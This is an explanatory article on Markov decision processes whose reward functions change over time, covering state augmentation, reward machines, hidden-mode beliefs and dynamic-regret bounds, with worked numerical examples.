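# Sequential decision-making when the reward function changes over time

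## Markov decision processes and the ways a reward can change

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now the usual framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In an MDP, a single fixed reward function scores every step, but people's wants, prices and employers' instructions change over time. The theory of sequential decisions under a changing reward function covers how to model such changes and what counts as a good choice when they occur. Economists have written about changing tastes since at least the 1950s. AI alignment researchers have taken up the subject more recently, because a person who uses an assistant for years will come to want different things, perhaps under the assistant's influence.

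### The parts of an MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) has four parts, written ⟨S, A, T, R⟩ in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of available actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the numerical reward for that transition. At each step, the decision-maker, or agent, observes the state, acts, collects the reward and moves to the next state.

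A decision process is Markov if what comes next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this condition as a restriction on the state, not on the process. If a fact about the past matters for the future, the modeler has to include it in the state.

A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, and possibly at each time. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which rewards count. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

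E_π [ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

E_π is the average over all sequences of events possible under π, weighted by their probabilities. With γ = 1, the total is a plain sum of the rewards. When there is no last step and no reward exceeds B, a γ below 1 keeps the total finite, at most B/(1 − γ).

Comparing whole policies one by one quickly becomes hopeless, since their number explodes with the horizon. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, cuts the problem into single steps. Let Vₜ(s) be the best expected total that the agent can still collect from step t onward, starting in state s. Then

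Vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

with a value of zero once the horizon is over. The best value now is this step's reward plus the value of wherever the step leads, for the action that makes the two together largest. Backward induction solves the last step, after which nothing follows, and then works back to the first.

The textbook's recycling robot is a small example. It collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. The textbook leaves most of the quantities as symbols, so this example uses its own numbers. Searching brings in three cans on average and waiting brings in one, with a reward of 1 per can. After a search on a high battery, the battery is equally likely to be high or low. When the robot searches on a low battery, half the time it collects three cans and the battery stays low. The other half of the time, the battery dies and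 someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3 and returns the battery to high. Recharging gives no reward and restores the battery to high. The robot acts for two steps, and rewards are not discounted.

| Steps left | Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 3 | 1 | – | search, 3 |
| 1 | low | ½·3 − ½·3 = 0 | 1 | 0 | wait, 1 |
| 2 | high | 3 + ½·3 + ½·1 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | – | search, 5 |
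| 2 | low | 0 + ½·1 + ½·3 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | recharge, 3 |

When its battery is low, the robot should recharge if two steps remain and wait if one remains. Its behaviour in the same state changes between steps even though its reward function stays the same, so a change in an agent's behaviour is weak evidence that its goal has changed. Discounting can also change what the robot should do. With two steps remaining and a discount factor γ, recharging is worth 3γ and waiting is worth 1 + γ, so waiting is better when γ is below one half. An observer could easily mistake the effect of discounting for a different goal.

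### Why a number can stand for what someone wants

The case for rewards rests on the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what a person's preferences must be like for this to hold. They start from a ranking of whole histories, and of lotteries over histories, and impose von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. The ranking must cover every pair and have no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, must leave their order unchanged. For any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two must be exactly as good. The expected value of some utility function u then reproduces the ranking.

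That already gives each step a reward equal to the rise in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that came before. To make the reward depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. When the same step x is put in front of two histories, the gap in value between them must shrink to γ(x) times its original size, where γ(x) depends only on x. Utility then takes the form u(x followed by h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h), which is the Bellman pattern of an immediate reward plus the discounted utility of the rest.

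Some people's preferences don't meet these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode only goals that are comparable and commensurable. Someone who cannot rank justice against mercy has no reward function in this sense. The theorem also applies to only one ranking at a time, so a person who ranks histories one way on Monday and another way on Friday has two reward functions, each fixed only up to a positive scale factor. Multiplying all of Friday's rewards by ten leaves Friday's ranking unchanged, so the theorem doesn't determine how to weigh Friday's rewards against Monday's.

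### Four situations under one name

Researchers usually write a changing MDP by putting a time index on its parts. Run and Ding (2026) index all of them, including the discount factor, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They sort the cases by what changes, how the change unfolds, and how well the agent can observe it. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask what changes and how, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether it can know the new value in *NS-Gym*, a software toolkit for testing agents in changing environments.

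Neither list includes the cause of the change. This is a serious gap for rewards, because an agent that can influence its own reward function faces a different problem from one that only has to adapt to changes in it. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does include the cause, which it calls the driver. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a passive change as one that occurs irrespective of the agent's actions, and an active change as one that the agent may affect. Economists call these exogenous and endogenous changes, respectively.

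Exogenous change can follow a known schedule. A taxi driver knows that demand is heavy in the morning rush and thin by ten o'clock. The schedule breaks the assumption of a single R: the driver needs a reward function Rₜ for each hour, and a policy that can prescribe different actions at the same street corner at different times. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly write a policy as a collection of sub-policies, one for each time step. Backward induction still works, with Rₜ in place of R. Suppose the robot's owner announces that cans will count double in the first of the two steps. On a low battery, searching now earns ½·6 − ½·3 = 1.5 at once and 2 afterwards, or 3.5 in all, against 3 for either waiting or recharging, and so the robot should take the risk. (Adding the clock to the state turns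 the schedule back into one fixed reward function, a device that goes by the name of state augmentation.)

Exogenous change can also come without warning. Suppose a delivery company changes what it pays a courier per trip. She may get a message with the new rates, a message saying only that the rates have changed, or no message before her pay slip arrives. NS-Gym lets a user set up each of these cases for an artificial agent. When change comes without warning, the state that the courier observes no longer contains everything that matters for her future earnings, and backward induction cannot start because Rₜ₊₁ is unknown. If the robot's owner had doubled the value of cans without announcing it, the robot would have recharged as before and earned half a point less on average than it could have. Research in this area usually assumes that the agent does not know the new rewards. Keplinger and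 colleagues tabulate eleven earlier models of changing environments. The reward can change in seven of them, and the agent does not know the new values in any of those seven.

Endogenous change is change in the reward function caused by the agent's own actions. Suppose someone who takes two sugars in her tea cuts down to none in January. For weeks the tea tastes thin, but by March she likes it and finds tea with two sugars sickly. Her actions have changed how much she likes the same cup of tea. An ordinary MDP doesn't allow for this, because T describes how actions change the state, but actions cannot change R. The textbook chapter treats the computation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. The tea drinker cannot set her tastes at will, but her actions do affect them. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward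 MDP allows for this by letting the transition function change the reward function along with the state. Whether a change is endogenous is a separate question from whether it is predictable, since the tea drinker may foresee the change in her tastes and be cutting down for that reason.

In the remaining situation, the behaviour has changed but the reward function has not, and the cause is in another part of the model. Satiation is the clearest example. A person who wanted breakfast at eight does not want another at half past eight. The model omits hunger, which belongs in the state.

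A change in beliefs can look like a change in reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may drop the preference when she stops believing it. If sound teeth are worth 10 to her and she thought fluoride raised her chance of keeping them from 0.6 to 0.9, the fluoride was worth 3, enough to justify a more expensive tube. Once she thinks fluoride makes no difference, it is worth nothing to her, though sound teeth are still worth 10. Her estimate of the transition function T has changed, but her reward function R has not. By contrast, the encyclopedia describes a man who grows tired of one brand of mustard and comes to like another better, which it counts as a change in basic evaluations. Both shoppers switch brands, so their purchases alone would not show which kind of change had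 occurred.

A standard MDP represents impatience with a constant discount factor γ, which is separate from the reward. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. When day 50 comes, she will presumably want the single apple, as if the value of apples had changed. No constant discount factor fits this pattern, because if one apple now is worth more than two apples discounted by γ, then multiplying both values by γ⁵⁰ makes one apple in 50 days worth more than two in 51. A discount rate that falls as the delay grows does fit, without any change in the value of an apple.

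### Breakfast, and what counts as state

Satiation seems easy to classify only because hunger is an obvious part of the state. Suppose an assistant can serve breakfast or do nothing. If the state leaves out hunger, serving earns 5 at 8:00 and −1 at 8:30, so the reward function has changed. The change is endogenous because the first serving caused it. If the state is instead "hungry" or "full", serving earns 5 when the person is hungry and −1 when they are full, and it moves them from hungry to full. The reward function is then fixed, and the reward received drops because the state changed, just as the robot's expected reward for a search drops from 3 to 0 when its battery runs low. The assistant collects the same rewards under either description, and the best course of action is the same.

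The formalism allows the richer state, and the textbook chapter includes states that are entirely mental, such as having just been surprised. Carroll and colleagues find it debatable whether satiation should count as a change of reward. They lean towards not counting it, but leave the question open for a practical reason. Methods that learn a reward function from people's ratings do not separate lasting preferences from hunger, mood or mistaken beliefs, so they treat a low rating of breakfast from someone who is full as a dislike of breakfast. Economists have counted satiation as a source of preference change, and a 2003 survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues listed it alongside habit formation and maturation.

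In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) take the richer-state approach to its limit. Some people want more good music the more of it they hear, and Stigler and Becker explain this without the traditional assumption that their taste for it grows. In their model, a listener enjoys "music appreciation", which she produces from listening time and a stock of skill built up by past listening. As her skill grows, appreciation takes less time to produce, so she consumes more of it. Heroin use instead depletes a stock of "euphoric capital", so the same dose yields less euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only a little as it takes more heroin to produce, he uses more heroin but gets less euphoria. In an MDP, both stocks are part of the state and change with past actions, while the reward function stays fixed.

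The Stanford encyclopedia, however, gives several reasons to think that preferences really do change. For example, models of habit and social imitation explain behaviour well, and self-restraint is hard to explain unless people are guarding against a future change in their motives. Such arguments probably could never refute Stigler and Becker, since a modeller can always add another stock to the state. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. It may well be right as a claim about which description is more useful for predicting what people buy.

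For someone who has to decide what to do, the more useful test is whether the person's evaluations at different times disagree about the same step. At half past eight, the full eater still agrees that breakfast at eight was worth having, so one table of rewards describes her evaluations at both times. The tea drinker may have no such table. In January she would have said that a cup with two sugars was a pleasure and would still be one in March. In March she may say that it is sickly, and that it was a poor way to drink tea in January too. The same step then has two scores. Carroll and colleagues use the label θ for whatever shapes a person's evaluations at a given time, and write the two scores as R_θ(s, a, s′) and R_θ′(s, a, s′). One can include θ in the state, as with hunger, but that doesn't settle which score should count.

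## Rewards that depend on time, history or a hidden mode

Adding hunger to the state turned the changing value of breakfast into a fixed reward function. This is an example of state augmentation, which adds whatever else the reward depends on to the state. Standard methods such as backward induction then work as before, but on more states. The number of extra states depends on whether the missing information is the time, some fact about the past, or something the agent cannot observe.

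### The time as part of the state

Take the recycling robot whose owner announces that cans will count double in the first of two steps. Replace each battery level s with the pair (t, s), where t is the step, and define a new reward function by

R̄((t, s), a, (t + 1, s′)) = Rₜ(s, a, s′).

R̄ never changes, because rewards that differed between time steps now belong to different states. The new transition function advances the clock by one and updates the battery as before. The robot's two battery levels become four states, and in general |S| states become H × |S|.

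"Low battery at step one" and "low battery at step two" are now different states, so the best policy can treat them differently. A policy with only one action for a low battery earns 3 on average, whichever action it is. A robot that searches on a low battery at step one but waits on a low battery at step two earns 3.5 on average.

With a fixed reward function, the best action depends on the time only through the number of steps left. Chen and Allen prove that if there is no last step, and the rewards, transitions and discounting never change, then some optimal policy follows the same rule at every step. A reward schedule like the taxi driver's removes that guarantee, however long she plans to work.

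But if the process has no last step, adding the clock to the state produces infinitely many states, and backward induction has no final step to start from. Chen and Allen show that one can treat the process as ending at some distant step H and work back from there. As H grows, the error in the value of any earlier step shrinks to zero. With rewards of at most 1 and a constant γ of 0.9, for example, all rewards more than 100 steps ahead add less than 0.0003 to the value. A repeating schedule is even easier to handle. If demand follows the same pattern every day, the taxi driver needs only 24 copies of each street corner, one for each hour.

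Chen and Allen also let the discount factor vary with the date and the transition. It may exceed 1 for a while, as when negative interest rates make money next year worth more than money now. The weights on all future rewards must still sum to no more than a fixed bound and approach zero in the long run. If the factor varies only with the date, the problem is equivalent to one with a different reward schedule, in which each Rₜ is multiplied by all the factors up to t. Because the factors depend on dates rather than delays, the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow, unlike for the person who planned on two apples but takes one when day 50 arrives.

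Chen and Allen's experiment changes the transitions over time, not the rewards, but it illustrates the same problem. A simulated robot has to cross a grid of 24 cells against winds that switch on and off in a six-step cycle. To get through, it must wait in one column for four steps and move on at the right moment. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, did not learn to cross. A version with separate values for each time step learned the 12-step route. Chen and Allen plot only one run of each, but the reason for the failure is clear enough. Ordinary Q-learning learns a single best action for each cell, and here the best action depends on the time step. The time-indexed version needs values for 200 × 24 = 4,800 pairs of step and cell. Since the winds repeat every six steps, 6 × 24 = 144 states would have been enough if there were no time limit.

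### Rewards that depend on the past

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. The paper defines a non-Markovian reward decision process, which is like an MDP except that the reward depends on the whole history of states. Nobody could list a reward for every possible history, so the paper uses formulas in a temporal logic, which has operators for time, to pick out the histories that deserve a reward. The operators refer only to the past, and include "previously" (true one step ago) and "once" (true at some step so far). Each formula comes with a reward, which the agent collects at every step where the formula is true.

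Suppose a mail robot moves between a depot and an office, and delivering a letter to the office is worth 10. Let G mean "the robot is at the office". Over five steps, the robot is at the depot, the office, the office, the depot and the office. Rewarding G gives 10 three times, once for each step at the office. Rewarding "once G" gives 10 four times, at every step from the first visit onwards. To reward only the first delivery, the designer needs "G, and not previously once G". A designer could easily write one of the other formulas by mistake, and rewarding G would give the robot a reason to stay at the office.

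Bacchus and colleagues turn such a formula into an ordinary MDP by regression, which means working out from the present state what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. If the robot is at the depot, G is false, so the formula is false whatever happened earlier. If the robot is at the office, the formula is true exactly when "once G" was false one step earlier. The robot therefore has to keep track of "once G", which is true if the robot is at the office now or if "once G" was true one step earlier. Tracking it requires no other facts about the past, so the procedure stops with a single yes-or-no label.

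That label is an automaton with two states, "not yet" and "done". The first arrival at the office moves it to "done" and pays 10, and it then stays there. Suppose the robot also earns 1 for every step that ends at the depot, where it sorts mail. The enlarged MDP looks like this:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot, not yet | stay | depot, not yet | 1 |
| depot, not yet | go | office, done | 10 |
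| office, done | stay | office, done | 0 |
| office, done | go | depot, done | 1 |
| depot, done | stay | depot, done | 1 |
| depot, done | go | office, done | 0 |

A robot that starts at the depot can never be in the state "office, not yet", so three states are enough. Over ten steps it can earn 19 by delivering the letter, going back and staying at the depot. A policy that ignores the label and fixes one action for each place earns at most 15. Under such a policy the robot cannot leave the depot once and later stay there, so it has to go back and forth.

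Adding one label at most doubles the number of states, but ten tasks that are each rewarded only the first time need ten labels, which can multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A reward for serving coffee within k steps of a request needs a counter with k + 1 values.

A reward machine is the same kind of automaton, but the designer can write it down directly. It has a finite set U of machine states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. Each enlarged state is a pair (s, u), so there are at most |S| × |U| of them. A learning algorithm with access to the machine can also compute the reward each real step would have earned from every other machine state. When the mail robot reaches the office a second time and earns nothing, it can still learn that the trip would have earned 10 if the letter had still been undelivered. *Do It for HER* (2026)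 extends the logical approach by specifying rewards in a first-order temporal logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists".

Some rewards depend on a running total, which can take many more values than a label. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time slots left. It can give three rides in A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each. If the aim is to maximise the geometric mean of the two neighbourhoods' ride totals, one ride in each scores 1 and the other two plans score 0. The taxi should therefore serve A if it has given no rides yet, and drive to B if it has given one.

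Peng and colleagues prove that the state needs to include only the place, the totals so far and the number of steps left. They round the totals to a grid of width α. A policy based on whole histories would have to handle roughly |S|ᴴ of them. Tracking totals requires fewer states, but the number can still be large. If each step adds at most 1 to each of d totals, there are about (H/α)ᵈ combinations for each place and each number of steps left. With two objectives, 20 steps and a grid of width 0.5, that is roughly 32,000 × |S| states.

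In these examples, someone had to spot what information the state was missing. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives that information from the preferences themselves, for a person who chooses how much to consume in each of a finite number of periods. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same physical state, the person values every future plan equally after either one, and both conditions still hold after any further step the histories share. Haskell proves that this is the coarsest summary of the past that supports a Bellman equation for these preferences. The resulting policy is as good as any policy that uses the full history, as long as the person's options don't depend on facts about the past that the summary leaves out.

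In one of Haskell's examples, a person's habit z moves towards their consumption c by the rule z′ = αz + (1 − α)c, and they enjoy only the excess of consumption over habit, c − z. If α is one half and the habit starts at 2, someone who consumes 2 and then 4 ends up with a habit of 3, as does someone who consumes 4 and then 3. The two histories are interchangeable from then on. If the modeller rounds the habit to 50 levels, the enlarged MDP has 50 × |S| states. The summary of the past is not always this small. If every detail of the past affects what a person wants, no two histories are interchangeable and the method has to keep the whole history.

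### A mode that the agent cannot see

The courier whose pay changes without notice has a harder problem, because she cannot add to her state something that she does not know. She can still plan if she knows which pay regimes are possible and how likely the company is to switch between them. This is a hidden-mode MDP: each mode has its own reward function, the mode changes at random whatever the agent does, and the agent never observes it directly. It is a special case of a partially observed MDP. The agent replaces the unknown mode with a belief, meaning a probability for each mode, and adds the belief to the state. (If she does not know the possible regimes or the chances of a switch, she cannot compute a belief, and needs the methods for learning under unknown change.)

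Suppose the courier can either make a trip, which may bring a bonus of 10, or work in the warehouse for a certain 5. In the generous regime, a trip brings the bonus with probability 0.8, and in the mean regime with probability 0.3. The generous regime lasts into the next day with probability 0.9, and the mean regime gives way to it with probability 0.2. Yesterday she thought the two equally likely. Before today's trip, the probability of the generous regime is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. She makes the trip and gets no bonus. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to

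(0.55 × 0.2) / (0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.7) ≈ 0.26.

Haskell uses the same kind of update for a hidden regime that affects the chances of future events instead of the reward.

Allowing for a possible switch overnight, the courier assigns a probability of 0.38 to the generous regime tomorrow. A trip would then bring her 4.91 on average, slightly less than the warehouse, so she should take the warehouse shift if tomorrow is her last day. If she has two days left, she should make the trip first, because she will learn something about the regime from whether she gets a bonus and can use that on the final day. Her expected total over the two days is 10.48 if she starts with a trip and 10.33 if she starts in the warehouse. Planning with beliefs accounts for the value of this information, which a simple comparison of expected pay would miss.

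With M modes there are only M × |S| combinations of mode and state, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs about the mode. Rounding probabilities to the nearest hundredth gives 101 beliefs for two modes and about 4.6 million for five, and each must be paired with every state in S.

A person's priorities may drift instead of jumping between a few modes. A multi-objective MDP gives a separate reward for each objective, such as speed and energy saving, and combines these into a single number using weights that add up to 1. If the agent can see the weights, it can add them to the state. If the weights change in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible sets for three objectives and 43,758 for nine. If the agent cannot see the weights, it needs a belief over all those sets, and an exact table is impractical.

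*BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) uses neural networks instead. In its model, the weights ωₜ and a budget that limits the cost of each step both move part of the way towards new random targets. With a drift rate of 0.25, for instance, weights of (0.8, 0.2) and a target of (0.2, 0.8) give new weights of (0.65, 0.35). The agent receives a noisy report of the weights and a late report of the budget. One network estimates the true weights and budget from the last few steps, along with its own uncertainty. The policy acts on a blend of these estimates and the latest reports, relying more on the reports when the uncertainty is high.

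Bui and Huynh compared their system with three existing methods on eight simulated tasks, seven with walking or running robots and one with the heating and cooling of a building. Their system had the highest average weighted reward on all eight. Its lead was large for a simulated humanoid (4.45 against 3.37 for the next best) and tiny for the building (7.08 against 7.03), where they report no spread between runs. These tests are little help in judging how well the methods keep to a changing budget, since none exceeded it on more than about 0.25% of steps.

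The more interesting result concerns how much of the past to use. A longer history averages out more noise, but more of it is out of date. Bui and Huynh derive a bound on the estimation error with one term that falls as 1/√L, where L is the length of the history, and another that grows with L times the drift rate. The bound is lowest when L is proportional to the drift rate to the power −⅔, so weights that drift eight times as fast call for a history a quarter as long. Their experiments fit this pattern, with the best average reward at a history of four steps:

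| Simulated task | No history | 4 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, 2 objectives | 4.40 | 4.54 | 4.40 |
| Four-legged walker, 4 objectives | 7.33 | 8.60 | 7.94 |
| Two-legged runner, 5 objectives | 5.36 | 6.98 | 5.92 |

It is less clear that the system infers what anyone wants. In the model, the separate rewards and the cost depend only on the state and the action, so they carry no information about the hidden weights. The history can help only because it contains earlier noisy reports, so the system is better described as cleaning up reports of a preference than as discovering one. On the five-objective task, letting the system's confident estimates completely override the reports cut the average reward to 1.66, compared with 6.94 for a more cautious blend.

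### Who scores the enlarged states

None of these constructions supplies the reward it needs for every enlarged state. The robot's owner decided that early cans count double, and a designer decided that a second delivery is worth nothing. The courier is paid in money under both regimes, so she can add one day's pay to the next. Haskell starts from a ranking that already compares the same plan after different pasts, such as a traumatic one and a happy one. He also assumes dynamic consistency, which means the person never disagrees with their later self about what to do from then on.

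Bui and Huynh score each step by the weights in force at that step. Suppose someone's weights on speed and safety move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), and an early step earned 5 for speed and nothing for safety. That step is worth 4 under the earlier weights and 1 under the later ones. Their objective counts it as 4, but the person may now think 1 is right. As with the tea drinker's θ, adding the weights to the state does not determine which value to use.

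## Learning when rewards change without warning

The courier could form a belief about the hidden pay regime because she knew which regimes were possible and how often the company switched between them. Without that knowledge, she can only learn from her pay, and no learning method is best for every pattern of change. Researchers therefore judge a method by its regret, which is how much less it earns than a benchmark chosen with knowledge of all the rewards. When rewards change, how well a method appears to perform depends heavily on the benchmark.

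### Static and dynamic regret

Suppose the courier chooses each day between the north and the south of the city. For the first 50 days, a day in the north pays 1 and a day in the south pays nothing. For the next 50 days, the payoffs are reversed. She earns 50 if she stays in one district throughout, and 100 if she starts in the north and switches to the south after day 50.

Static regret is the shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight, and dynamic regret is the shortfall against the best policy for each moment. In this example, those benchmarks earn 50 and 100. A courier who never leaves the north earns 50, so her static regret is 0 and her dynamic regret is 50. A courier who takes ten days to notice the change and then moves south earns 90, so her static regret is −40 and her dynamic regret is 10.

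Static regret is too lenient here, since a courier can have zero static regret while earning nothing half the time. But dynamic regret can be too strict for any strategy to do well on. If a coin toss decides each morning which district pays, every strategy earns 50 on average while the benchmark is 100, and no amount of learning can close that gap.

In an MDP, the benchmark also has to deal with the state. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, define dynamic regret as the expected value of

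Σ [ J*ₜ − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where J*ₜ is the long-run average reward of the best policy if the rewards and transitions of step t lasted for ever. Even a perfectly informed agent may fall short of this. If moving between districts takes the courier a day, she can earn at most 99, but the benchmark stays at 100.

### Known transitions and arbitrary rewards

A low static regret is achievable even if an adversary picks the rewards. Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour proved this in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009) for an agent that knows the transition function. The adversary fixes a sequence of reward functions in advance, and after each step the agent sees the whole reward function for that step, including the rewards of actions it did not take. Their algorithm gives every state its own set of weights, one for each action, and repeats four steps:

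1. In the current state, pick an action at random, with probabilities proportional to that state's weights.
2. Observe the reward function rₜ.
3. For every state and action, compute Q(s, a), the value of taking a once in s and then following the current policy, as if rₜ lasted for ever. (Values here are relative to the policy's average reward, which keeps them finite.)
4. Multiply the weight of each action in each state by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a small learning rate.

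With η = 0.1, an action worth 2 more than another gains about 22% in weight relative to it. One day's rewards therefore shift the policy only slightly, and an action has to do well repeatedly before it dominates.

The proof uses the fact that, in an MDP with any one reward function, the difference in average reward between a fixed policy and the agent's current policy equals the average difference in Q between the actions they choose, taken over the states that the fixed policy visits. If the weights in each state keep this difference in Q small over time, the agent's total regret is also small. The proof also depends on the slow updates, which keep the states the agent visits close to those its current policy would visit in the long run.

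The resulting static regret is of order τ²√(T log|A|), where T is the number of steps and τ is the mixing time, roughly how long the effect of the starting state takes to fade. The regret per step shrinks as 1/√T. The number of states does not appear in the bound, but the theorem requires every policy to mix quickly, which rules out environments where a single mistake has permanent effects. Even-Dar and colleagues also showed that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transitions change as well.

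*Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) keeps the same setting, with known transitions, arbitrary rewards between −1 and 1, and the best static policy as the benchmark. Its guarantee is impressive given how little it assumes about the rewards, but it covers only static regret, so it doesn't ensure that the courier earns more than about 50.

### A budget for change

To bound dynamic regret, researchers limit how much the rewards may change in total. The variation budget is

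Δ = Σ maxₛ,ₐ | rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a) |,

the sum over time of the largest change in any single reward. The courier's rewards jump once, by 1, so Δ = 1. If the north's pay fell by 0.01 a day for 100 days while the south's rose by the same amount, Δ would also be 1. With the daily coin toss, the pay switches on about half the mornings, so Δ is about 50 over 100 days. When transitions change too, the usual approach is to add a similar sum for them.

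With a budget in place, forgetting becomes useful. The simplest method cuts the T steps into blocks of length n and starts learning afresh in each block. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, give a clear account of the trade-off. Learning a fixed reward function over n steps costs a regret of about √n, and there are T/n blocks, so relearning costs about T/√n in total. Within a block, the rewards drift away from what the agent has learned. If they change by Δ_I during the block, each of its n steps can cost an extra amount of order Δ_I, which adds up to at most about nΔ over all the blocks. For a million steps and Δ = 1, ignoring constant factors, the two costs are:

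| Block length | Blocks | Relearning | Outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

The last total is more than any agent could earn, so an agent that never restarts has no guarantee. The contributions to regret balance when n is about (T/Δ)^(2/3), which gives a dynamic regret of order Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3).

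No method can improve on that rate in general. Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi showed this in 2014 for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. Suppose one of two actions, chosen at random in each block of n steps, has an average reward 1/√n higher than the other's. Telling them apart takes about n noisy observations, by which time the block is over, so the agent loses about √n per block and T/√n overall. The changes between blocks use up about (T/n) × (1/√n) of the budget. Setting this total equal to Δ gives n = (T/Δ)^(2/3) again, and a loss of order Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). Weichao Mao and colleagues later extended the lower bound to MDPs.

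### Sliding windows and restarts

Wang Chi Cheung, David Simchi-Levi and Ruihao Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use a sliding window instead of blocks. For each state and action, their agent averages the rewards and next states from the last W steps. It puts a margin of error around each average, which is wider for actions it has rarely tried recently. It then plans as if the most favourable possibility within those margins were true, follows the plan for a while, and recomputes. This optimism makes the agent return to neglected actions, which lets it detect whether they have improved.

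When transitions also drift, averaging data from different times can make some states look almost unreachable, and a plan based on those averages may be very poor. Cheung and colleagues therefore widen the margins further. Their algorithm's dynamic regret grows as Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4), with additional factors for the numbers of states and actions and for how long it takes to get from one state to another. If Δ is unknown, a second algorithm learns which of the possible window lengths yields the most reward.

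Mao and colleagues' RestartQ-UCB reaches the better exponents by restarting. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The agent faces many episodes of H steps each, grouped into epochs. At the start of an epoch, it sets the value of every action to the highest total reward it could earn from that point. It always takes the action with the highest current value. As observations come in, it lowers the value towards the average it has seen plus two bonuses, one that shrinks with experience and one that allows for drift within the epoch. When the epoch ends, it discards everything it has learned.

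A formula gives the number of epochs. For 4 states, 2 actions, 8-step episodes, a million total steps and a variation budget of 8, it gives 50 epochs of 2,500 episodes each. The dynamic regret is of order S^(1/3)A^(1/3)Δ^(1/3)HT^(2/3), where S and A here are the numbers of states and actions.

The formula needs Δ, which an agent facing unannounced change is unlikely to know. Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo removed this requirement in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021). They run several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, some over long stretches and others over short ones that begin at random times. A fresh copy carries no old data, so it can discover an improvement that the older copies would miss. The agent restarts if a fresh copy earns more than the old estimates allowed, or if it earns much less than those estimates predicted. Its dynamic regret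 is of order

min { √(LT), Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) },

up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of stretches during which nothing changes. With a single jump in a million steps, L is 2 and the bound is about 1,400 instead of 10,000. Many small changes make L large, and then the bound in terms of Δ is the more useful one.

### Improvements since 2025

The exponents for MDPs already match the lower bound, so recent work has mostly extended the results to other kinds of algorithm and problem, or tried to close the gap between the theory and actual performance. Jali and colleagues give the first guarantee for a policy-gradient method that does not estimate the transitions. Such a method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, which makes it easier to use when states or actions are continuous. Theirs goes back to choosing actions uniformly at random at the start of each segment. The guarantee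 is weaker, as the rates show for a million steps and Δ = 1, again ignoring constants and the size of the MDP:

| Method | Rate | Regret | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Luo; RestartQ-UCB | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| Jali and colleagues | Δ^(1/6)T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 0.1 |

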